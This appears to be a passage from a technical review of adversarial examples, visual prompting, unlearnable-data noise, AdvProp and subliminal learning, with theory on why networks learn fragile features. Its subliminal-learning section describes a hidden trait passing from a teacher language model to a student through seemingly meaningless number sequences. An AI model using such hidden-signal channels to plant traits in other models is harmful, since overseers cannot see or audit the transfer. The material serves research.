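Without any training of the overlay, using all the scores worked better on average than the earlier methods did after 200 passes through the data. Training the overlay for 20 passes then added 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the house-number and traffic-sign datasets. Nine of the 12 datasets showed no gain.

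YORO's average is also close to the 67.9% that Chen and colleagues report on the same 12 datasets for a linear classifier fitted to a ResNet-18's embeddings without any pattern. So for most of these tasks, the frozen network already extracted the useful information, and much of the accuracy that earlier patterns seemed to add came from making up for a poor mapping.

Images of house numbers are the clearest exception. On these images, learned patterns beat linear classifiers in both Bahng's and Chen's experiments, and training the overlay raised YORO's accuracy by 24 points. A fixed pattern can evidently make a network's outputs include information about digits that was not accessible in them before.

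Recent results for CLIP are similar. In 2025, Cai and colleagues published AttrVR, which describes each class with several sentences about its attributes, and DVP, which learns several patterns instead of one. Li and colleagues compare these methods on 11 datasets and four versions of CLIP, using 16 labelled images per class. Average accuracy is 63.4% with an ordinary learned pattern, 70.0% with AttrVR and 71.4% with DVP. YORO, which uses DVP's sentences but doesn't train a pattern, reaches 77.2%. Training a pattern as well gives 77.0%.

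YORO did worse than DVP on satellite images with one version of CLIP, scoring 82.3% to DVP's 88.5%. On the most accurate version of CLIP, its average lead over DVP was only 1.5 points, so the better mapping mattered less when the model was already strong.

### What each method's gain measures

| Method | Labels it requires | What it changes | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicable aid | The true label of every test image | Each image separately | How easily small changes control the network |
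| Unadversarial patch on benchmark photographs | The true class of every test image, to choose the patch | Part of each image | How reliably the network reads a mark designed for it |
| Unadversarial patch on a real object | The object's class, known when the designer prints the patch | The object's surface | How much easier the marked object is to identify |
| Unadversarial landing pad | The pad's position in training images | The pad's surface | How much easier the pad is to locate |
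| Adversarial reprogramming | Labels of training images only | The same surrounding pattern for every image | That a fixed pattern can make a frozen network perform a new task |
| Visual prompt | Labels of training images only | The same border or overlay for every image | How well the pattern adapts the network and compensates for a poor mapping or wording |
| YORO without pattern training | Labels of training images only | How the outputs translate into new labels | How much useful information the outputs already contained |

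## Patterns and hidden signals added to training data

Researchers can also add a signal to the training data and leave the test images unchanged. Because they made the signal, they know what a network could have learned from it. The effects vary widely. AdvProp, a training method that adds adversarial images, raises accuracy on ordinary photographs, while "unlearnable" noise raises it only on images that carry the noise. In subliminal learning, a student network learns a skill by imitating a teacher network's seemingly irrelevant outputs, but in experiments with digits this worked only when both networks started with the same parameters.

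### Adversarial images as extra training examples

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer takes a small batch of images, computes the mean and variance of each internal value across the batch, and uses them to rescale the values. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from ordinary ones, so a mixed batch yields statistics that fit neither kind well. AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and trains it as follows:

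1. Take a batch of ordinary training images.
2. Attack the network in its current state to make an adversarial copy of each image.
3. Run the ordinary images through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial copies through the auxiliary ones.
4. Add the two losses, both computed with the true labels, and adjust the parameters to lower the total.

The network uses the same parameters for both kinds of image everywhere else. After training, developers discard the auxiliary layers.

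Xie and colleagues used attacks that changed each pixel value by 1 to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The larger B8 rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, while versions smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points. The table gives the results of training on the same mixture of images with only one set of normalisation layers.

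| Network | Ordinary images only | Mixture, shared normalisation | Mixture, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Adversarial images lowered the ResNets' accuracy with shared normalisation and raised it with separate normalisation. Separation made little difference for EfficientNet-B7, so it cannot fully explain why adversarial images help. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can handle ordinary and adversarial images with one set of statistics. As evidence, they tested AdvProp networks on ordinary photographs using the auxiliary normalisation layers, which had processed only adversarial images during training. The smallest EfficientNet lost 3.4 points of accuracy, while the B7 lost only 1.9.

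An adversarial copy contains a signal for a wrong class but keeps its true label, so the network can lower its loss on the copy by giving that signal less weight. The gain on clean images therefore probably doesn't come from using non-robust features more. Xie and colleagues describe the adversarial images as data augmentation that prevents overfitting. Their comparison with AutoAugment, which automatically chooses changes such as rotation and shearing, fits this description. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.0% accuracy with simpler preprocessing. AutoAugment raised this by 0.5 percentage points, AdvProp by 0.9 and both together by 1.2.

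The gains were larger on harder test sets. On Stylized-ImageNet, which removes the original textures but keeps the overall shapes, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy improved from 21.8% to 26.6%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, it improved from 37.7% to 44.7%. The Stylized-ImageNet result suggests that the network used shape more, but neither test measures how much it relies on non-robust features.

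Later papers have added little to this explanation. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) both repeat the account of mismatched statistics. *Fast AdvProp* is mainly about the amount of computation AdvProp needs, since it must attack the network throughout training. In that paper's experiments, shortening AdvProp to 15 passes through the data severely reduced accuracy.

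### Noise that makes photographs unlearnable

Other researchers add noise to training images to stop networks from learning anything useful from them. The aim is to let people post photographs online without helping a company train, for example, a face recognition system. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, compute "error-minimising noise" by solving

minimise over θ the average of [ the minimum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed δ ]

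Huang and colleagues use the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. They alternate between training a network briefly on the noisy images and adjusting the noise to lower that network's loss. If the noise alone brings the loss close to zero, there is little loss left for the network to reduce by learning the visible content. Amicable aid uses the same inner search, but it applies the result to test images and leaves the network fixed.

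The noise can differ for each image or be the same for a whole class. On CIFAR-10, the noise could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the class-wise procedure stopped only when its network classified more than 90% of the noisy images correctly. A new ResNet-18 trained on images with class-wise noise scored 16.42% on clean test images, compared with 94.95% after training on clean images. With a separate pattern for each image, the score was 19.93%. On 100 ImageNet classes, class-wise noise with a limit of 16/255 reduced accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

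To check whether the network used the noise, the researchers took clean test images and added the noise pattern of another class. When at least 80% of the training images had carried class-wise noise, the network predicted the added pattern's class roughly three quarters of the time or more. The researchers changed only the signal and the output changed with it, which is evidence that an audit of an existing classifier seldom provides.

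The noise must be tied to the label to work. Random noise that differed for every image did not stop the network from learning. With one random pattern per class, the network first learned something useful from the photographs, then lost much of its accuracy on clean images as it came to rely on the patterns. Developers could avoid this loss by stopping training after about 15 passes through the data, whereas error-minimising noise prevented useful learning from the start.

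A collector who also has clean images can still train a good classifier, because the noisy images do not interfere with what the network learns from the clean ones. A network trained only on a clean 20% of CIFAR-10 scored 84.30%, and adding the other 80% with class-wise noise raised this only to 87.23%. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird pictures, the network misclassified almost all clean test birds but did well on the other nine classes.

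The researchers altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face collection. A network trained on the collection identified those 50 people in 16% of their unaltered photographs and everyone else in 86%. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of those 50 people showed the same person, because it had learned from everyone else's photographs how to compare faces.

Adversarial training also weakens the protection. It brought accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images back to about 85%, even though all the training images carried noise. This is expected because the noise is a non-robust signal, which an adversary with the same limit of 8/255 can cancel. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which explains part of the remaining gap to 94.95%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduces noise that minimises the loss left after an adversarial attack,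 so that the noise remains easy to learn even during adversarial training.

### Noise that a linear model can read

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that error-minimising noise can reveal an image's label even when the noise is computed separately for each image. Huang and colleagues had thought that such noise had no explicit correlation with the label. Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave each noise pattern the label of its image and fitted a linear classifier to the patterns alone. It classified 100% of them correctly. The same kind of classifier could fit only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, so the perfect score was not due to an ability to memorise any large set of images. The patterns were almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in the space of pixel values divide one class from another.

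This doesn't yet show that linear separability is what stops the network from learning the photographs. To test that, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without consulting any network or photograph:

1. Choose a different corner of a many-dimensional cube for each class.
2. Scatter random points around each corner, one for every image in the class.
3. Turn each point into a picture by repeating each of its numbers over a block of 8 by 8 pixels.
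4. Scale the picture down until people cannot notice it, and add it to an image of that class.

The procedure took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with almost an hour for error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the result scored 13.54% on clean test images, down from 94.69%. On 100 ImageNet classes, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. The blocks were necessary because when each number affected only one pixel, the random cropping and flipping that developers routinely apply during training made the noise ineffective, and test accuracy stayed high.

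A network can detect a signal this small because tiny changes add up across thousands of pixel values, as in the earlier example of plus and minus signs. The synthetic noise contains nothing that helps with clean images, so it can only be a shortcut. The experiment is strong evidence that an imperceptible signal can displace recognisable features that predict the same label. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) shows that separability is not required, with an example of noise that makes a dataset unlearnable without being linearly separable.

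They also dispute that networks trained on such data learn only shortcuts. They found that these networks learn useful features, and that reweighting those features can produce high accuracy on clean images. A network can therefore contain the information needed to recognise a cat and still often misclassify clean images of cats, because its output depends mostly on the noise.

### Why adversarial images can help or harm

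Ordinary adversarial perturbations can make a dataset unlearnable too. Yu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with such perturbations and true labels scored 6.25% on clean images, worse than guessing. The network probably learns from the perturbations, as in the experiments with relabelled adversarial images, but here the labels don't match the perturbations, so it may learn that signals for "deer" mean "cat".

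AdvProp also trains on adversarial images with true labels, yet it raises accuracy, probably because of two differences. The images that made CIFAR-10 unlearnable came from a network that had finished training, so their perturbations stayed the same and the new network could learn them as a reliable signal. AdvProp computes new perturbations against the current network at every step, so the next attack targets signals that the network has begun to rely on. AdvProp also trains on the clean version of every image, where a rule such as "deer signals mean cat" would fail.

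The strength of the attack may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that adding a separate adversarial perturbation to each image did not stop a network from learning, but they used only 20 steps to compute each perturbation, while the attack that Yu and colleagues tested used 250.

### What pretrained layers filter out

Most of these experiments train a network from random starting parameters. In practice, developers often adapt a network already trained on a large dataset to a new task. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested unlearnable noise on a pretrained network. They used a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers, kept some blocks fixed, and trained the rest on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. "Autoregressive noise" is a type of unlearnable noise generated without a network.

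| Training images | No blocks fixed | Last two blocks fixed | First two blocks fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

The network recovered much of its accuracy on clean images when the first two blocks were fixed. Wang and colleagues describe the first column as training from scratch, so the other columns differ from it in both the starting parameters and the freedom to adjust them. The results for autoregressive noise separate these effects better. Pretraining with the last two blocks fixed did not protect against this noise, so the early layers must account for the recovery.

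Wang and colleagues then compared the network's internal values for an image with and without the noise. In the early layers of the pretrained network, the two sets of values had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a network trained from scratch on noisy images, the similarity fell steadily from layer to layer as the network amplified the noise.

The researchers attribute the difference to frequency. Early layers trained on photographs respond mainly to coarse detail, while the noise is relatively stronger in medium and fine detail, so the fixed layers would pass on the photograph and weaken the noise. Networks recovered even more accuracy when the researchers pretrained them so that their early layers were better at identifying classes. This supports the idea that early layers matter, but the change could affect more than the response to certain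 frequencies. Testing the coarse 8-by-8 blocks that Yu and colleagues used would help check the frequency explanation, because a filter that removes only finer detail should let them through.

Noise designed for a particular set of pretrained parameters still worked, holding accuracy to 28% in one test, but accuracy rose to 45% or more for networks with other pretrained parameters. Wang and colleagues therefore propose noise that affects the early layers much as natural image content does. Whether a network learns a planted signal thus depends partly on what its earlier training lets it detect and partly on how well the signal predicts the label.

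### Learning digits from random noise

In subliminal learning, the training images can contain no useful signal at all. The signal is in the target outputs, which a student network learns to reproduce. Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025, mainly in language models, but they also demonstrated it with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier has the usual ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The experiment goes as follows:

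1. Create a teacher and a student with identical random starting parameters.
2. Train the teacher on labelled MNIST digits, using only its ten digit outputs to compute the loss.
3. Show both networks images of random noise, and train the student to match the teacher's three spare outputs.
4. Test the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The student is never trained on digits, digit labels or the teacher's digit outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it still reached over 50% accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with different random starting points. Accuracy averaged 55.28% and ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%.

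The three spare outputs carry information because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Training the teacher to recognise digits changes those layers, which also alters the spare outputs. The student has to change its own hidden layers to reproduce the altered outputs, and they tend to change in a similar way to the teacher's.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this explanation with a simpler network that had one hidden layer.

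| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting parameters as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting parameters | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the spare output weights trained | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers either changed the starting parameters or kept the hidden layer fixed. Accuracy rose sharply as they increased the number of spare outputs from one towards ten, then levelled off at about 83%. Each spare output is one weighted sum of the hidden values, so a few of them reveal only part of how the teacher's hidden layer has changed.

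The student learned more about digits from random noise than from real pictures of digits. Li and colleagues suggest this is because noise activates a wider variety of the network's internal features, while the digits all activate a similar few. Constant images and digits with shuffled pixels worked even worse than real digits, or failed.

### The theorem and its limits

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that changes its parameters by Δ, and let J be the table that records how strongly each spare output responds to each parameter. The teacher's spare outputs then change by approximately JΔ. If a student with the same starting parameters takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its spare outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

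η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. Multiplying this change by the teacher's, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Because the teacher moved in the direction that most quickly lowered its loss on digits, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation, whatever images the student sees. The argument no longer applies if the student and teacher start with different parameters, because their outputs then differ mainly for reasons unrelated to digits.

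The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured, at each step, whether the change that improved the student's match with the teacher would also improve its digit classification. It did on 78.1% of steps, but only slightly. The average cosine similarity between the direction that improved the match and the direction that would improve classification was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated.

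The researchers tested whether such a weak tendency could produce the effect by removing it. Whenever an update pointed partly in the direction that improves digit classification, they subtracted that part and kept the rest. The student still learned to match the spare outputs about as well as before, but its accuracy on digits dropped from 55.28% to 10.14%. This is good evidence that the small overlap, accumulated over many steps, causes the transfer in this experiment. The subtraction is not a practical defence, because the researchers needed labelled digits to calculate which part to remove.

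These signals work only between models that share a starting point, unlike the useful part of adversarial perturbations. Networks with a different design from the original also learned from relabelled adversarial images, so the information in those images was not tied to one set of parameters.

### The language-model version

In the language-model version, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, have it write sequences of numbers, and then train a student model on those sequences. Li and colleagues did this with the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, it named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of its answers. This rose to 91.1% after training on numbers from the teacher told to love cats, compared with 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

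*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removes the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives evidence that most of the transfer depends on a few positions in the text, where teachers with different preferences would write different things.

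Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of added parameters. LoRA cannot explain the digit result, which also occurs with ordinary training of the whole network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the student learns to add a fixed set of numbers to its internal values, much as the teacher's instruction does. The paper tests this on the digit classifier by letting the student adjust only its biases, the constants added at each layer. Accuracy stayed close to 10%, so the paper limits its explanation to language models.

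## Why training finds these features

Experiments show that networks learn faint and fragile signals, but they don't explain why ordinary training leads to them. Most theoretical work on this question uses artificial datasets simple enough for exact calculation. Theories differ on whether the cause lies in the data or in the network.

### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers:

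x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₍d+1₎ drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost useless on its own. Its mean is only 0.03 from zero and its standard deviation is 1, so its sign matches the label about 51% of the time.

Averaging the 10,000 weak features leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An adversary can reverse this by shifting every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The shift is small compared with each feature's natural variation, but it makes the average's sign wrong 99.87% of the time.

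| What the classifier uses | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of all weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Best combination of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The weak features reach 99.87% accuracy on their own, but adding them to the strong feature raises accuracy by only about five percentage points. The same pattern appeared in Mouton and colleagues' medical images, where features added less accuracy than they achieved alone.

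No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate on ordinary examples is e, its accuracy under this attack is at most

e × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19e, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary examples. A 99% accurate classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so on the rest it must follow the weak features against the strong one. If an adversary reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, the result is indistinguishable from an example in that 5%. The classifier again follows the weak features, which now give the wrong answer. Examples whose strong feature is right make up 95% of the data, and under attack the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all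 examples.

The argument depends on the strong feature being imperfect and the weak features holding the only other information about the label, not on a shortage of data. Some results on real datasets, particularly MNIST, fit this. When Tsipras and colleagues used few MNIST training examples, adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images. As they added examples, the benefit disappeared and standard training became more accurate. If a shortage of data were the only reason robust networks are less accurate, adding examples should have closed the gap. But the experiments used no more data than the existing training sets contain, so they cannot rule out that far more data would help.

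Perturbations transfer in this model because every accurate classifier has to rely on the same weak features. The model less easily explains the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool one network and no others. However, Tsipras and colleagues note that with limited data a classifier can give weight to features that match the label only by chance, and these features would differ between training sets.

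People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, but the model assumes that no classifier can. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore brittle signals that the networks use. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may still depend on brittle features and so lose accuracy when robust training removes them.

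### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues extended this model to features that vary by different amounts. Their two classes are normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread:

x drawn from N(y · μ, Σ)

Here μ is the mean of the positive class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The learner estimates both from examples by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then classifies x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, because a given difference between the classes stands out more there.

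This weighting amounts to measuring distance in standard deviations of the data. The adversary's limit is on ordinary distance, which treats a step of one unit the same in every direction. Directions in which the data barely vary are therefore non-robust features, because a short step in ordinary distance covers many standard deviations.

Suppose a classifier uses two features, a sturdy one with class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fragile one with class means of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The fragile feature alone is right 99.87% of the time and the sturdy one 97.7%. Maximum likelihood gives the sturdy feature a weight of 2/1² = 2 and the fragile one a weight of 0.3/0.1² = 30. The class means are about four units apart, but a change of only 0.43, almost entirely in the fragile feature, moves an example from the mean of one class to the decision boundary.

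Robust training keeps the estimated mean but replaces the covariance with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and λ is a number that gets smaller as the adversary's limit grows. The formula comes from a slight simplification that becomes exact as the number of dimensions increases, so a two-feature example is only an illustration. With 1/λ = 0.5 it gives these results:

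| | Standard learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on sturdy feature | 2 | 1.07 |
| Weight on fragile feature | 30 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on ordinary examples | 99.98% | 98.4% |
| Change needed to move a class mean to the boundary | 0.43 | 1.93 |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the classes | 78° | 17° |

The robust learner behaves as if the fragile feature were much noisier than it is. It loses 1.6 points of accuracy but becomes more than four times as hard to fool. The last row may explain why the robust network gave the clearer map of the kidney scan. Many attribution maps are based on gradients, and a robust classifier's gradient points more directly from one class towards the other.

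Ilyas and colleagues also derive how much an adversary can raise the loss in this model. A direction in which the data have variance s contributes

(Cs / (Cs − 1))² − 1

where C is the price the adversary pays for distance. With C = 200, the fragile feature contributes 3 and the sturdy one 0.01. For a fixed total variance, the sum is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two distances then agree. The formula does not contain μ, so it describes how badly the adversary disturbs the learner's model of the data and says nothing directly about lost accuracy.

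In both models, robustness reduces accuracy because of the data themselves. Ilyas and colleagues caution that the data don't always force this tradeoff. They describe very similar distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet training with any standard loss leads to one that is accurate but fragile. Only robust training finds the better solution. A fragile network therefore doesn't prove that its task requires fragile features, since the fragility may result from which of several good solutions training reaches.

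### Predictive features and available features

Many researchers attribute such preferences to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest rule that fits. In 2020, Shah and colleagues showed that a network can rely entirely on the simplest predictive feature, even when more complicated ones predict the label better. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that the smallest perturbations that change a classifier's prediction lie in a few directions shared across images, and suggests that deep classifiers mainly exploit simple and brittle features.

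"Simple" is hard to define for a neural network. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replace it with a measure of how quickly a network learns a feature. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For extremely wide networks this table stays fixed during training. Mathematicians can then split the training labels into independent patterns, the kernel's eigenvectors, and calculate how fast the network learns each one. With squared error as the loss, the part of the error that belongs to pattern i shrinks in proportion to

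e^(−rλᵢt)

where r is the learning rate, t is time and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network still has 63% of the slower pattern's error left when the faster one's has fallen to 1%.

Lim and colleagues work out the eigenvalues for a linear network, which has no activation functions, trained on clustered data. Suppose one cluster holds 90% of the examples and another, with the opposite label, holds 10%. Their centres lie one unit from the origin at right angles to each other, and the examples scatter around them with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The eigenvalue is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 for the large cluster's direction and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the small cluster's, so the network learns the large cluster's direction five times as fast.

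Being learned first would not matter much if the other direction caught up. But the size of the final weight on each direction is

share of examples / (variance + share of examples)

which is 0.9 for the large cluster and 0.5 for the small one. If the variance were only 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and 0.990. The advantage of the larger cluster therefore survives training because real examples scatter around their centres. This would explain why a network trained mostly on waterbirds in front of water can fit the few exceptions in its training set and still misclassify new birds on land.

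Earlier papers attributed such errors to the max-margin bias, the tendency of the usual loss to keep pushing examples further from the boundary. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large outputs, which stops this push, gives a linear network the same relative weights as training with squared error would. Those weights still favour the larger cluster, so the max-margin bias cannot be the only cause.

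They then separate two properties of a feature g that takes the values +1 and −1:

predictability = average of y · g(x)

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

Predictability has the same form as the usefulness that Ilyas and colleagues define. In the second formula, K is the kernel and g is the list of the feature's values on the training examples. Availability is high when g resembles the patterns the network learns fastest.

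On the Waterbirds dataset and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blonde hair, a pretrained ResNet-18 followed a shortcut label that was less predictive than the true label but more available. On handwritten digits with a corner patch that indicated the label, a larger patch made the shortcut more available. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so a close match between those labels and the predictions is expected. The availability score is a more independent result, though Lim and colleagues report that it can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the labels.

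The theory makes different predictions for the two kinds of fragile feature described above. A linear network learns faster along directions in which the data vary more, including the distance between classes. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the 10,000 weak features rise and fall together with the label. The average squared value along their shared direction is 10, compared with 1 for the strong feature, so the combined weak signal is highly available and training should find it first. In the two-feature example, the average squared values are 5 for the sturdy feature and 0.1 for the fragile one, so training should find the fragile feature much later. Availability therefore explains well why a network would learn a background colour or a faint signal spread evenly over the whole image. It does not obviously explain why a network would learn weak fine detail in photographs, where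 most of the variation is coarse.

### Batch size and noise as an evolutionary game

The kernel theory treats the patterns a network can learn as fixed, although real networks change them during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, try to model that change. They distinguish a core feature, which determines the label without exception, from a shortcut, on which the network relies wrongly. They assume that the network contains a separate part, or subnetwork, for each. Training then becomes a game:

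1. Each training example is a player that pushes the parameters in a direction that mainly strengthens either the core subnetwork or the shortcut subnetwork.
2. After each update, a player's payoff is the drop in its own loss.
3. The strategy with the higher average payoff gains players in the next round.
4. Occasionally a player switches strategy at random.

Li and colleagues model training as a game in which the training examples are the players. They prove that, under certain conditions, the examples settle on the shortcut if every update uses the whole training set, but on the core feature if updates use small random batches and the training set is large enough. When every update uses the whole set, each example's payoff depends on the same average, so the examples that favor the core feature early on gain little while the shortcut is ahead. Random batches sometimes contain many of these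 examples, whose effects on the update then reinforce one another.

Noise in the data can favour a shortcut over the core feature. A network that sorts images by colour cannot fit the exceptions by colour alone, but it can fit them by memorising their random noise. This lowers its loss without teaching it any more of the core feature. In the model, if the noise is strong enough and the shortcut starts ahead of the core feature, more noise leaves the shortcut further ahead at the end of training.

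Li and colleagues tested these ideas by training networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. It accounted for 25.4% of the variation between images, and the digit group accounted for 16.6%. As the kernel theory would predict, the networks learned colour first and relied on the digits later. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it.

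The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of batch is modest. A network trained on the full set scored 97.10% on test images from the same source, and one trained on batches of 128 scored 98.06%. Using colour alone would give about 90%, so both networks had mostly learned the digits. The theorem for small batches also doesn't fully explain what happens in practice, because developers routinely train image classifiers in small batches and these classifiers still learn shortcuts.

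The assumption of separate subnetworks is also uncertain. The researchers froze a trained network and fitted new output weights, first for digits and then for colour, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit task used three and the colour task used one other. A few neurons are therefore enough to read out each feature, but the penalty discourages the use of any others.

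### Why perturbations alone can teach a network

A theory of fragile features should also explain the relabelling experiment, in which networks learned to classify ordinary photographs from images that looked mislabelled. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues allows an exact version of this experiment, which shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the opposite class and gives each example the opposite label. The weak features then have exactly the new class's distribution, but the strong feature contradicts the new label 95% of the time. The best classifier for this relabelled set therefore gives the strong feature a negative weight. It is still right on 99.4% of ordinary examples, because the weak features outweigh that error. Real networks did much worse with fixed targets, so the calculation explains why such learning is possible but not how well it works on photographs.

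In that calculation, the adversary knew which features to shift. A real perturbation comes from a trained network, and a linear classifier shows how the perturbation can pick up information about the classes. If training starts from weights of zero, every step adds multiples of training examples to the weights, positive for one class and negative for the other, so the final weights are a sum of these multiples. A perturbation that follows the weights adds a faint copy of that sum to the image. The perturbation is therefore made of training data, though it may look like noise because thousands of images overlap in it.

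In 2024, Kumano and colleagues proved that learning from perturbations works in networks with one hidden layer if the training examples are orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. Ordinary photographs don't meet this condition, because most share broad patterns of light and dark. The effect therefore doesn't require a deep network, but the proof doesn't predict how large the effect is in deep networks.

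*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the same experiment without fragile features. In its account, natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images. A network's decision boundary stays close to that surface and bends around the training images in shallow dimples. Suppose the boundary passes a small distance ε below every picture of a cat and ε above every picture of guacamole. An attack moves each cat down by 2ε, just past the boundary, and each guacamole up by 2ε. A second network trained on the moved pictures and their new labels learns that guacamole is low and cats are high. The original cats lie above the moved ones, on the second network's "cat" side, so it classifies them correctly.

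This account needs few assumptions, but Nakkiran's perturbations are a problem for its simplest form. They also pushed images across the first network's boundary, yet a second network trained on those images learned almost nothing useful. The direction in which an image leaves the surface evidently matters, which is easier to explain if some directions carry features of the data.

### Many features in few dimensions

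A rival theory finds the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with 500 internal values has room for 500 directions at right angles to one another. If the network needs to represent several thousand features, it can assign them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Reading off the strength of feature j then gives

aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

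where aⱼ is the feature's true strength, vⱼ is its direction, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures its overlap with feature i. The second part is interference. On ordinary images it stays small because few features are active at once. An adversary can activate many. If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising all of them by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as much as if the target feature were fully present.

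The idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attack goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. The paper left open how far this applies to real networks, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

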